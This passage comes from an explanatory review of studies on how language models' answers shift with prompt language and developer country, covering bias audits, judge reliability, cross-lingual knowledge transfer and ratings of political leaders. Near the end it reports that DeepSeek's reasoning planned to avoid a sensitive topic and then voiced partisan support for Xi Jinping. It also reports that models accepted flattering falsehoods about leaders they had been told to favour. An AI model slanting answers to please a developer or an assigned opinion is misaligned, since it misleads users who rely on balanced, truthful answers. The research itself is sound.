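The difference is larger than this small number makes it seem. In English, texts against the issue outnumbered texts in favour by 18 percentage points, while in Chinese, texts in favour led by 23 points. Someone who saw only the label of one text could guess its language correctly about 63 percent of the time at best, compared with 50 percent by chance.

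The divergence alone does not show that direction, because swapping the two columns gives the same number. It also does not depend on the order of the categories, so a shift from "only pro" to "mostly pro" counts as much as an equal shift from "only pro" to "only con". Finally, it is sensitive to changes in rare categories. Refusals rose by 3.2 points but contributed seven times as much to the divergence as neutral texts, whose share fell by 6 points.

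The figure of 0.077 also pools all 30 issues, so if the Chinese texts were more favourable on one issue and less favourable on another, the two shifts could cancel out. When Lim and Röttger calculated the divergence between languages separately for each China-related issue, across the four models, it ranged from 0.015 for trade with the United States to 0.348 for Chinese foreign influence campaigns.

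Small divergences on single issues may be partly due to chance. Divergence can't be negative, so random variation raises it on average. Two independent sets of 200 texts with the same underlying percentages would typically show a divergence of about 0.01 bits. The effect is negligible for DeepSeek-V3's pooled figure, which is based on 3,000 texts in each language.

### Replacing one name with another

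When a model writes freely about Sweden and Algeria, its texts differ partly because the countries do. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, avoid this problem by changing only the name in a text. One of their sentences describes an entity that published an ambitious policy plan but whose funding claims collapsed when its partners asked for proof. The correct label is "not credible", whether the entity is Sweden or Algeria. If the model's prediction changes with the name, the name must have caused the change.

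The researchers give each possible label a weight, positive for good outcomes and negative for bad ones. A model's raw score for an entity e in a sentence is the average weight of the labels, according to the probability the model assigns to each. They then calculate

δ = (score for e − average score for all entities) / standard deviation of those scores

and average δ over about 1,000 sentences per task. An entity with a positive result gets better labels than its peers for the same evidence.

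Elbouanani and colleagues tested 16 downloadable models on 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries and territories. The models performed 12 tasks, such as judging financial risk or breaches of international law, in three languages and four prompt formats. The audit produced 1.9 billion data points, and the researchers describe it as the largest bias audit so far.

Western countries scored +0.277 on average, and those of the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, scored −0.053. Sweden scored highest (+0.62) and North Korea lowest (−1.26). Western companies also scored higher than those from the Global South, but the gap was smaller (+0.045 against −0.023). Google had the highest company score (+0.82) and PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, the lowest (−0.59). Left-wing politicians scored higher than right-wing ones. The effects were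 stronger in larger models, and instruction tuning weakened them without reversing them.

The averages hide differences between tasks. Israel scored above average on three of the four country tasks but −0.427 on breaches of international law. Financial companies scored well on product quality and badly on regulatory violations. A single "bias score" for Israel or for financial companies would therefore be close to meaningless.

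The scores are also easy to overinterpret, because δ measures an entity's position relative to other entities. Suppose a model gives the correct label "not credible" a probability of 95 percent for a typical country and 97 percent for North Korea. With weights of +1 for "credible" and −1 for "not credible", the raw scores are −0.90 and −0.94. If the standard deviation across countries is 0.02, North Korea gets a δ of −2, even though the model chose the right label every time. The audit is very good at showing that a name has a consistent effect, but telling whether the effect would change a decision also requires knowing how often the chosen label changed.

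Another worry is that the language model GPT-5.1 wrote the sentences. The researchers compared the results with those from real tweets, news and financial texts. For the two versions of Llama 3 70B that they report in most detail, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. This is good support for the results, although GPT-5.1 had also rewritten some of the real texts to remove identifying details.

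The audit and the bilingual writing test seem to give conflicting results on the effect of prompt language. Elbouanani and colleagues found that prompts in Chinese and Russian reduced the effects but did not remove the pro-Western pattern, whereas Lim and Röttger found that Chinese prompts produced more favourable texts on China-related issues. The two studies used different models and also measured different things. In the audit the model only labels the evidence it is given, while in the writing test it chooses what to mention. The prompt language may well affect that choice more than it affects how the model reads a sentence.

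### Forecasts scored against outcomes

Unlike the other procedures, the share-price study by Cao and colleagues has a correct answer for every company. If ChatGPT forecasts 19 yuan, DeepSeek forecasts 17 and the price turns out to be 16, their errors are +3 and +1. The average of such errors over many companies shows whether a model is too optimistic, and the average with the signs ignored shows how accurate it is. A model that is 3 yuan too high for half the companies and 3 yuan too low for the rest has an average error of zero, even though every forecast is off by 3 yuan.

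The gap between the two models does not depend on the outcome. If the price had been 20, the errors would have been −1 and −3, still 2 yuan apart. The outcome is needed only to decide which model was closer. On that question, the thousands of companies are weaker evidence than they appear, because share prices tend to rise and fall together. With only one date, an unexpected market rally that month would have made the more optimistic model look better. Using several dates would make the test fairer.

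Percentage errors are useful as well, because expensive shares can dominate an average error in yuan. The price being predicted must date from after the model's training data ends. Otherwise the test may measure the model's memory of the price rather than its ability to predict it.

### How reliable the judge is

Most of these procedures depend on a person or model judging how favourable a text is. Lim and Röttger had two people per language label 500 texts, half in English and half in Chinese. They measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.772 for English and 0.761 for Chinese, so the raters disagreed a little less than a quarter as much as they would have by guessing, which is decent for a judgement of tone. In *IssueBench* alpha was 0.97, but the raters had co-written the paper and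 some had helped to write the guidelines.

The researchers then tested six models against the human labels and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a *macro F1* of 0.813. For each label, F1 combines the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct with the share of texts deserving the label that the model found. Macro F1 averages the scores for the six labels equally, so refusals count as much as neutral texts although they are far rarer. The figure is uncertain because the test used only 500 texts, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.751 to 0.861.

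Many of the judge models' errors are harmless. In *IssueBench*, the judge was Llama 3.1 70B, and most of its errors came from confusing "only" with "mostly". It almost never mistook a text in favour for one against. Merging those "only" and "mostly" labels raised its macro F1 from 0.77 to 0.88.

The bilingual study's instructions are partly to blame. They define "mostly pro" as about 90 percent positive and exclude any text with a clear tendency from "neutral", so a text that is 70 percent positive fits neither. The English version also describes a typical "4" but calls it a core example of "2", apparently because of a copying mistake. Gemini did well despite this mistake.

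A more serious problem is that macro F1 counts errors without showing their direction. A judge that tends to read formal Chinese prose as praise could still score 0.8, but those mistakes would all add to the apparent effect of language. Other candidate judges scored unevenly across the two languages, with Mistral Medium 3 at 0.809 in English and 0.755 in Chinese, and Qwen3 at 0.708 and 0.764. Gemini's two scores were almost equal, which is encouraging, but it could still err mostly in one direction within each language.

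Human raters can't catch a bias that they share with the judge. The raters in the bilingual study were students from Singapore and mainland China, and Americans might have defined "neutral" differently. Repeating the analysis with a judge from another country would help show whether the conclusions hold.

A judge model might also favour models from its own developer. Lim and Röttger avoided this by using Gemini as the judge, since they tested no Google model. Qwen3 would have labelled texts from its own family. In *IssueBench*, Llama 3.1 70B labelled its own texts as well as those of other models. The risk is probably smaller when the judge only identifies a stance than when it picks the better of two answers, but a judge could still easily label its own habitual phrasing as neutral.

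### Translation and the English baseline

Comparing answers across languages requires a question that means the same thing in each. Lim and Röttger translated their prompts by hand and checked them, but the issue with the largest gap between languages, Chinese foreign influence campaigns, is hard to translate. In English, "influence campaign" suggests covert propaganda, while the Chinese phrase is closer to a drive for influence abroad, which sounds much less sinister. The prompt's wording may therefore explain part of the gap. Elbouanani and colleagues, who used the translation service DeepL and had native speakers check the results, accept that wording may also explain some of the differences they found between languages.

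The choice of script or dialect also matters. Buyl and colleagues wrote their Chinese prompts in simplified characters, which are official in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. They wrote their Arabic prompts in the formal standard language, which they note may bring out the views found in official communication more than those found in everyday speech.

Researchers often start from English without having decided that it is neutral. Buyl and colleagues sorted people into political categories using GPT-4 and the English Wikipedia, and they acknowledge that this may impose a Western view of who counts as corrupt or peaceful. The audit's sentences were also first written in English. People can also treat English as the baseline when they interpret results. DeepSeek-V3's share of wholly favourable texts on China-related issues was 11 percent in English and 30 percent in Chinese, which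 fits equally well with Chinese inflating the praise and with English suppressing it.

### The raw model and the app

Researchers usually send prompts through a programming interface or run the model on their own machines, because typing 36,000 requests into an app is impractical. The app may give different answers, because the developer can add a system prompt, a web search or a filter. Lim and Röttger mention press reports that DeepSeek at first answered questions about Tiananmen Square candidly and later refused them. A test of the model alone would miss any refusals that came from a filter in the app.

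A company can change its chatbot app without notice, and an outsider usually can't tell whether the model or the software around it produced an answer. Running the same questions through the app and directly through the model on the same day would show how much the surrounding software affects the answers.

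## One model asked in different languages

If a user asks one model the same question in English and then in Lithuanian, the same parameters produce both answers. A systematic difference between the answers must come from how the model responds to each language, or from software around the model, such as a search tool that fetches different pages. Some studies find very large differences between languages, while others find almost none.

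### Knowledge that stays in one language

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza found in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) that a model can give inconsistent factual answers in different languages. According to *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), earlier research on this problem mostly used encoder models, an older type that represents text but does not write replies, and whose smaller training sets were easier to inspect.

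A finished commercial model is a poor place to look for the cause, because outsiders don't know how often it saw a fact in each language. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, therefore trained their own models and added 2,048 invented facts to the training text. One was "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages, always in varied wording. The researchers then tested the model with multiple-choice questions in both languages and fitted the equation

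accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B + ε

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of documents that stated the fact in languages A and B. β_A is the accuracy gained in A from one more document in A, and β_B is the accuracy gained in A from one more document in B. The transfer score is 100 × β_B/β_A. At 100 percent, a document in the other language teaches as much as one in the language of the question, and at zero nothing crosses over.

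In a small model trained on equal amounts of English and Arabic, a document in one language improved answers in the other only 0.9 percent as much as a document in the same language as the answers, averaged over both directions. At that rate, it takes about 110 documents in one language to match one in the other. For English and Russian, the figure was 1.9 percent. A model about 20 times larger reached 5.9 percent, so it would still need about 17 documents to match one.

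Arabic differs from English in grammar, script and much else, so Gaber and colleagues next removed all those differences by pairing English with a copy of itself. A model reads text as numbered *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The copy had the same words and grammar as the original but a separate set of token numbers. The model learned the two versions without connecting them. Transfer between them was −2.6 percent, which amounts to none, since noise can push the estimate slightly below zero.

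Shared vocabulary helped, but only in large amounts. A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an *embedding*. When the researchers made matching tokens in the two copies share 20 percent of their embeddings, transfer rose to 8.6 percent, and at 50 percent it rose to 82.7 percent. Transfer is harder between real languages such as English and Arabic, where replacing Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary raised it to at most 12.6 percent. Separate vocabularies therefore cannot be the only obstacle.

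Much larger models have a milder version of the problem. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested five of them on rare local facts that probably appear in only one or a few languages of the training text. After adjusting for how well each model reads each language, they found that the models were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the question was in the same script as the original source. Sharing a language family made no significant difference beyond that.

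Names are part of the difficulty. When Bandarkar and colleagues supplied the key name as it is written in the source language, accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and 0.5 points on the rest. A model may know a monastery or a company by its Serbian name but fail to recognise the English spelling. The test itself may also cause some of the gap, because rare names often have no agreed spelling in another script.

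Knowledge about local subjects transfers worst between languages. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a small model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text. In the strictest version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the people and places in their test. Most of what the model had learned about them in English did not carry over to Persian. The model did little better than chance on subjects rooted in the Persian-speaking world, which are far rarer in English text, although it did moderately well on the ones mentioned most often.

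Oji and colleagues also found that easy tests exaggerate how well knowledge transfers between languages. If a question asks where an Iranian was born and the wrong answers are cities around the world, a model can pick the Iranian city from the person's name alone. It needs to know the birthplace if the wrong answers are other Iranian cities. A model asked in English about an obscure Chinese company could likewise write something plausible from the sound of the name.

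The transfer rates from these small models shouldn't be applied to ChatGPT or DeepSeek, which have far more parameters. Gaber and colleagues also kept translations of the same document out of their English and Arabic text, while ordinary web collections contain many. But the experiments show how a model could have the regulator's letter to Hubei Wuchangyu in its Chinese training text and still leave it out of an answer in English. Missing information is then hard to distinguish from a failure of elicitation, because the model has learned the information but doesn't use it when asked in English.

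### Who invented the radio?

A model can also have learned a name in every language but produce it much more often in one. *Same question, different history* gives the example of the radio, whose invention Italians credit to Guglielmo Marconi and Russians to Alexander Popov.

In June 2026, the researchers sent 1,380 fixed prompts about disputed credit for 21 inventions and discoveries to five Chinese models, five American models and one European model. Each dispute had an open question ("Who invented the radio?") and questions that offered two names, all in 12 languages. Sending every prompt to each model five times gave 75,896 usable answers. A model judge listed the claimants named in each answer, and a second judge agreed with 98.4 percent of its decisions on the answers that both coded.

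For the radio, the researchers matched each of five claimants to a language:

| Claimant | Matched language | Answers naming him in that language (%) | In the other 11 languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marconi | Italian | 100 | 98 |
| Popov | Russian | 85 | 48 |
| Tesla | English | 72 | 71 |
| Landell de Moura | Portuguese | 56 | 51 |
| Bose | Hindi | 36 | 29 |

Marconi appears in almost every answer, whatever the language. The verdict is also fairly steady, since 78 percent of all radio answers presented the credit as disputed and under 1 percent named one inventor as settled fact. The list of rivals changes with the language. A student who asks in Russian will very probably read about Popov, while one who asks in another language has, on average, about an even chance of doing so.

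Missing knowledge can't explain all of this, because the models named Popov in nearly half of the answers in other languages. They mention him more readily in Russian. The table probably understates the difference, because only one of the 15 radio prompts in each language was the open question. The other 14 included two names, and an answer usually repeats a name from the question.

Across all the disputes, asking in a claimant's matched language raised the odds of naming that person (the probability of naming them divided by the probability of not naming them) by 80 percent. For open questions alone, the odds tripled. The probability itself rose by an average of only 6.3 percentage points, partly because people such as Isaac Newton appear in practically every answer in every language.

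The study included magnetic resonance imaging as a control because English is the matched language of all three claimants, so no two languages have rival candidates. Peter Mansfield was still named in 98 percent of the English answers, compared with 94 percent in other languages. A difference of about four points can therefore arise without any national rivalry. The six-point gain for Antonio Meucci, Italy's candidate for the telephone, looks weak by comparison, but Popov's 37-point gain is far larger than the control difference.

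Some claimants were named no more often in their home country's language than in others. Romanian answers about insulin named Nicolae Paulescu 68 percent of the time, and answers in other languages 69 percent. Carl Wilhelm Scheele, Sweden's claimant for the discovery of oxygen, did no better in Swedish than in other languages, even though Sweden commemorates him well. The researchers found no official commemoration of Jost Bürgi, but German answers about logarithms still named him nine points more often than answers in other languages did. The home-language gain was larger on average for claimants whose countries commemorate them, but commemoration clearly isn't the whole cause. The length of a person's Wikipedia article in the language of the question explained little of the effect.

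### Which companies come up

Language had a larger effect on answers about companies. *The Language Blind Spot* (Żatuchin, 2026) asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about 66 brands from 11 countries in northern, Baltic and central Europe. Fifteen prompts in 12 languages produced 35,640 answers. Some prompts asked which companies lead an industry in a given market, so Żatuchin could count how often the models mentioned each brand without being given its name.

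Switching from English to the home language raised that share by 80 percentage points for 24 mostly local brands, such as the Lithuanian post office and the Estonian supermarket chain Selver, but by only 15 points for 41 multinational and pan-European brands.

Tone changed much less. On a 100-point scale, answers in the home language were about 6 points warmer towards local brands and 10 points warmer towards the larger ones. Even this difference may be partly an artefact, because the program that scored tone tends to score long, list-like answers as negative, and the English answers were longer than, for instance, the Finnish ones. Counting names avoids this scoring bias.

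All three models searched the web, so a question in Lithuanian may have brought back Lithuanian pages. The study shows what a customer would read, but it can't separate what the models learned in training from what they found in the search. Żatuchin works with a company that sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers and that benefits if there is a large blind spot in English. The raw answers are public, and a jump of 80 points is worth checking against them.

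### Ratings of leaders and advice to users

Language also affects how favourably models rate political leaders. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models 39 survey-style questions about the leader of each of 197 countries, first in English and then in Mandarin. These included questions about approval, fear and whether the leader "can get things done". The researchers converted the answers to a score from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable) and classified the leaders as democratic or authoritarian using V-Dem, an academic database on political regimes.

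All eight models rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English. The leaders' average score across the models rose from −0.07 to +0.10, close to the English average for democratic leaders (+0.11). But the average for democratic leaders also rose in Mandarin, to +0.21. Most of the change was therefore a general rise in ratings, and only about 0.06 of the 0.17-point increase was specific to authoritarian leaders. Buyl and colleagues had also found higher ratings overall in Chinese.

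The gap between the two groups of leaders narrowed in Mandarin for six models and widened slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Beta. The scores for Grok and Claude 3.7 Sonnet deserve less weight because both models often refused to answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think state-aligned text or translation may explain the smaller gap in Mandarin. Answers about China's own leaders would test the state-aligned text explanation more directly.

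In a second test, which did not mention politics, the researchers asked each model for a role model of each of 222 nationalities and had a judge classify any politicians the model named. On average, 36 percent of those politicians were authoritarian in English and 42 percent in Mandarin. The authoritarian politicians included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. Models sometimes seem to take "role model" to mean a historically important person. Defining the term to rule out that meaning made such answers less common but did not eliminate them.

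In all these comparisons, the language might matter only as a clue to where the user lives. Jeripity Venkata (2026) tried to separate language from location in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* by adding a sentence such as "I am from India" to some prompts. The prompts described ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave ageing parents for a job abroad. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered for users from ten countries, and two model judges scored the advice from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first).

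The cleanest comparison keeps the stated country fixed and changes only the language. Claude's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4's was 0.09 points more individualist, but this difference was not statistically significant. Averaged over the three models, the effect was only 0.03 points, because the real effects in Claude and Gemini cancelled out.

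Naming the country had a larger effect. Adding the sentence that named it to prompts already in the local language lowered the average score from 3.94 to 3.74. These differences are small and come from only ten machine-translated dilemmas, and the two judges agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58).

The study's main claim is that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion, as measured by the World Values Survey. That comparison is loose. For example, the study compares advice on whether someone should see a therapist with how important religion is to people in that country.

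### Studies that find little effect

Models' political opinions have been quite stable across western European languages. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2026) used 239 political statements from earlier work by Ceron and colleagues, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. To avoid mistaking random variation for an effect of language, they first tested whether 15 models kept the same answer when the wording changed, and analysed only the six that passed at least half of the checks on average.

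Overall, none of the other four languages differed significantly from English in how left-wing or right-wing the answers were. But German, Spanish and Italian answers favoured environmental protection more than English answers did, and three of the six models also differed between languages on that issue and on the welfare state. Differences between models were much more common than differences between languages.

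A model could still give similar answers across languages if its training had produced a separate political leaning in each language and these happened to match. Weeber and colleagues tested this by further training two of the models on statements from party manifestos, in English only. One version of each model was trained to favor left-wing positions and another to favor right-wing ones. The answers shifted almost equally in all five languages. If the leanings had been separate, only the English answers should have changed.

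This is strong evidence that the effects of post-training in one language can spread to others, at least among these five. However, the models were small or old (the best known was GPT-3.5), and the researchers think Chinese or Arabic might give a different result. The finding is compatible with that of Gaber and colleagues, who measured how obscure facts spread between languages with different scripts during pre-training.

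Songhori (2026) tested more distant languages in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*. The project is named after a book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty depends on a balance between the power of the state and the power of society. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored both kinds of power from 0 to 10 for each decade of a country's history. Songhori then repeated the exercise for France, China, Chile, Iran and Lebanon with the prompts translated into each country's main language, such as Persian for Iran or Arabic for Lebanon.

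The typical difference between the English and translated versions was 0.3 to 0.5 points, and the largest was 0.53, for Iran. The ups and downs also matched closely, with correlations of 0.86 or higher. A model's answers in Persian showed much the same rise in state power after the 1979 revolution as its answers in English.

The design probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. The scores are averages over four models, so opposite shifts like those of Claude and Gemini in the advice study would cancel out. The models also had to use a fixed scoring guide. Songhori treats the differences as a lower bound because the models often wrote their reasoning in English even when the prompt was in another language.

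### What explains the split

The studies' results differ less when the shifts are on a common scale. The table shows each shift as a percentage of the full range of its measure.

| Study | What could change with the language | Shift (% of full range) |
|---|---|---|
| Żatuchin | Whether an answer names a local brand | 80 |
| *Same question, different history* | Whether an answer names Popov | 37 |
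| Żatuchin | Whether an answer names a larger brand | 15 |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Rating of authoritarian leaders | 8 |
| Żatuchin | Tone towards a brand | 6 to 10 |
| *Same question, different history* | Whether an answer names a claimant, on average | 6 |
| Songhori | Scores for a country's history | 3 to 5 |
| Jeripity Venkata | Individualism of advice, with the country named | 2 to 4 |

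Ratings moved by a few percent of the scale, whether or not the researchers described the effect as important. All the very large shifts were in which names appeared in the answers. Even a small shift in ratings can matter, because models use only part of the scale. The 8 percent rise for authoritarian leaders was about as large as the gap between the ratings of democratic and authoritarian leaders in English.

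The distance between languages explains some of the pattern. In the invention study, the odds of naming a claimant rose by 120 percent when the matched language used a non-Latin script and by 49 percent when it used the Latin alphabet. But Żatuchin found the largest effect using only languages written in the Latin alphabet, while Songhori found one of the smallest using Chinese, Persian and Arabic. Language family explains even less. Finnish and Estonian are related, but answers about brands in Finnish grouped with those in German and Swedish, and answers in Estonian with those in Latvian and Lithuanian. Żatuchin suggests that Finnish business coverage relies heavily on English and Swedish sources.

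A second explanation is that languages differ in how closely they are tied to one country. A question in Lithuanian almost certainly comes from a Lithuanian, while one in Spanish could come from any of some twenty countries. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could also affect training. In small models trained on artificial data, facts learned in one language carried over to another only when the model developed a shared representation of the languages. This depended on how easy the languages were to tell apart and how closely particular facts were associated with particular languages.

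Jeripity Venkata's figures allow a rough test. If the language already indicates the country, adding "I am from ..." should change little. Four of the results fit this. The added sentence lowered the individualism score by 0.53 points for Mexico in Spanish and 0.40 for Nigeria in English, but by only 0.11 for South Korea in Korean and 0.02 for Russia in Russian. However, the score for China in Chinese fell by 0.45, and the score for Brazil in Portuguese rose by 0.17. Each average rests on only 30 answers, so both the pattern and the exceptions may be noise.

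The topic seems to matter most, particularly whether the answer depends on names little known outside one language. Żatuchin's study gives the best evidence because it tested local and larger brands with the same models and the same kinds of question, and the local ones gained five times as much. Oji and colleagues' finding that subjects rare in English text hardly transfer also supports this. By contrast, the Iranian revolution is well documented in every major language, and a model doesn't need to recall any names to agree or disagree with a statement about taxes. But the topic can't be the full explanation, because the leader ratings changed even though the models didn't have to name anyone.

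None of these studies cleanly separates the language in which a model reads a question from the language in which it writes. In the invention study, 99.2 percent of answers were in the language of the question. Its researchers propose asking in one language and requiring the answer in another. If a model asked in Russian still names Popov when it has to answer in English, the language of the question led it to name him, but if it no longer names him, the cause was writing in Russian. The existing evidence conflicts. The models Songhori tested often wrote their reasoning in English and showed little effect of language. The models Bandarkar and colleagues tested almost always reasoned in English too, but did worse when the question and the source used different scripts.

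## Models built in different countries

Buyl and colleagues concluded from their study of political figures that language models reflect the ideology of their creators. If they are right, an American model and a Chinese one should judge the same politician differently even when both answer in the same language. Other research supports this conclusion for much of what models write about the United States and China, but it fits less well with the models' moral values, their verdicts on United Nations resolutions and some of their ratings of world leaders.

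### Ratings of political figures

Buyl and colleagues tested 19 models in November and December 2024. Six were American, four Chinese, three Russian and two French, with one each from Germany, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Every model described 3,991 people in up to six languages and then rated its own descriptions. In the version published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026, the researchers labelled the people with 61 tags, such as human rights, environmentalism and nationalisation, adapted from a scheme that political scientists use to analyse party manifestos. Each combination of model and language, such as GPT-4o in French, therefore has 61 average ratings, one for each tag.

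Principal component analysis finds the single scale on which these combinations differ most. Here that scale ran from what the researchers call progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, and it accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation. Gemini, from Google, and Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, were near the progressive end. Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, were at the conservative end. A second scale, running from criticism of China to support for free markets and a world with several great powers, accounted for another 11.3 percent.

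The 54.7 percent measures how well one scale summarises the differences, and a model's country may explain much less than that. Answers also varied by language along the same scale, with those in English, French and Spanish towards the progressive end and those in Arabic, Chinese and Russian towards the other. Only six models answered in all six languages, five Western models and Alibaba's Qwen. The Russian models answered only in Russian and English, so half of the answers in their average were in Russian, compared with a small minority of those in the Western average.

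On average, Western models gave relatively high ratings to people associated with human rights, peace, equality and minority groups, while Arab models gave them relatively low ones. Chinese models were especially critical of opponents of the Chinese government. Russian models favoured people associated with Russia and the Soviet Union, but they also rated both supporters and opponents of the United States relatively highly, which doesn't look like a consistent ideology. None of the models was Indian.

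Buyl and colleagues compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese to find the people the two groups rated most differently. The 20 people the American models favoured most, relative to the Chinese models, were mainly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The 20 people the Chinese models favoured most, relative to the American models, were mainly leaders of the Soviet Union, North Korea, Russia and China. The comparison is a fair guide to what a typical user in each country would read, but it can't separate the effect of language from that of the developer's country, because both change together.

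Models from the same country also differed. Answering in English, Gemini was more favourable than the other American models to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and Grok to those associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Among the Chinese models, answering in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen gave higher ratings to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan to those associated with central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was building for the Chinese market, while Alibaba wanted Qwen to compete with Western models internationally. This is plausible, but it is a guess based on the models' answers, and the study did not try to identify causes.

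Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, thinks the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation", but he expects them to matter because so many people will use the models (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

### Language compared with origin

Lim and Röttger could separate the influence of a model's country of origin from that of the prompt language because all four of their models wrote about all 60 issues in both English and Chinese. On China-related issues, every model produced a larger share of texts wholly in favour when prompted in Chinese than in English. The share rose from 10.9 to 30.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and from 6.3 to 29.5 percent for Qwen3, and for the American models from 7.0 to 16.7 percent (Llama 3.3) and from 6.0 to 22.1 percent (GPT-4o-mini).

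Subtracting the share of all texts against an issue from the share of all texts in favour gives a simple balance for each model:

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

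In English, all four models wrote more texts against the China-related issues than for them, and the two Chinese models were only slightly less negative than the two American ones. In Chinese, GPT-4o-mini was closer to DeepSeek-V3 than to Llama 3.3. Anyone who asked only GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 about China would conclude that the language of the question matters far more than the developer's country.

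The results on US-related issues suggest the opposite. The American models had a positive balance in both languages, while the Chinese models had a negative one. Switching to Chinese widened the gap because the American models became more favourable and the Chinese models less so. The split by origin is clear, although these balances measure positions for or against an issue, which is not always the same as for or against the country.

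Lim and Röttger also used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure, for each issue, how far American and Chinese models differed in the same language and how far English and Chinese answers differed for models of the same origin. The average divergence was 0.0663 for language and 0.0559 for origin, a small but statistically significant difference. Language had the larger effect on subjects such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, the handling of Covid-19 and technological self-reliance. For example, GPT-4o-mini's texts about Xi's governance were mostly neutral in English and most often supportive in Chinese. Origin had the larger effect on other subjects, including American influence in Latin America, American economic policy and the American response to the Houthi attacks in the Red Sea.

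The overall ranking therefore depends on the list of issues. Half of the 60 issues concerned China, where language tends to matter most, and origin could have ranked first if more had concerned America. The ranking also depends on the choice of models, because one unusual model has a lot of influence when there are only two per country. The models did divide by origin on some China-related issues. Chinese models were more favourable or neutral about the treatment of Uyghurs, control over Tibet and cyber-espionage, while American models were more critical.

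Chupilkin's study of the Ukraine war gives some further evidence that language matters. He ranked countries by how pro-Ukrainian the models' answers were in each country's official language, and the order was broadly the same for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three companies are American, so this shows only that the effect of language is not limited to one developer.

### Models that depart from their home country

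In *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and the French model Mistral to rate six world leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). The ratings covered the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy above neutral overall, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump below it. Every model except DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping below neutral.

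Even so, DeepSeek rated Macron above Xi, and it rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Among countries and territories, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. Mistral rated Macron no higher than the other models did.

Chang and colleagues distinguish *relative* bias, a difference between models, from *absolute* bias, a difference between the ratings one model gives. DeepSeek rates Xi more favourably than GPT-4o does, but no more favourably than it rates Macron. Journalists who call a model "pro-Chinese" rarely specify which comparison they mean.

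DeepSeek rated Xi and China higher in Chinese than in English, so the language of its training text probably affects its ratings. Its developer's rules seem to affect them too. In one response, its written reasoning described Xi as a highly sensitive topic and mentioned avoiding comment on domestic policies. The answer then included the sentence "We resolutely support President Xi Jinping's leadership". A model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer, but the "we" in that sentence is unlikely to have come from neutral web pages.

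A model's opinion of a leader can affect its judgement of factual claims about that leader. Chang and colleagues instructed DeepSeek and GPT-4o to hold a particular opinion of a leader and then asked how far they agreed with false statements about that leader. The more favourable the opinion, the more both models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as the claim that Putin knelt before Xi in Moscow. However, DeepSeek's disagreement with unflattering falsehoods about Xi and Macron stayed the same whatever opinion it had been given. Because the researchers supplied the opinions, the experiment shows only that DeepSeek's own view of Xi could lead it to accept false claims, not that it does.

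Models' moral values match their national origin even less closely. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. In one, respondents rate how well statements about care, loyalty, authority and other moral concerns describe them. In the other, taken from the World Values Survey, they rate whether 19 actions, such as divorce and euthanasia, are ever justifiable. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of thousands of people in China and the United States. Their measure of similarity, once adjusted for some respondents giving higher ratings across the board, is the same as a correlation.

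Chinese and American models both answered World Values Survey questions more like Americans than like Chinese people. Their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was from China, reduced the gap slightly. Questions about homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and claiming benefits without entitlement mattered most.

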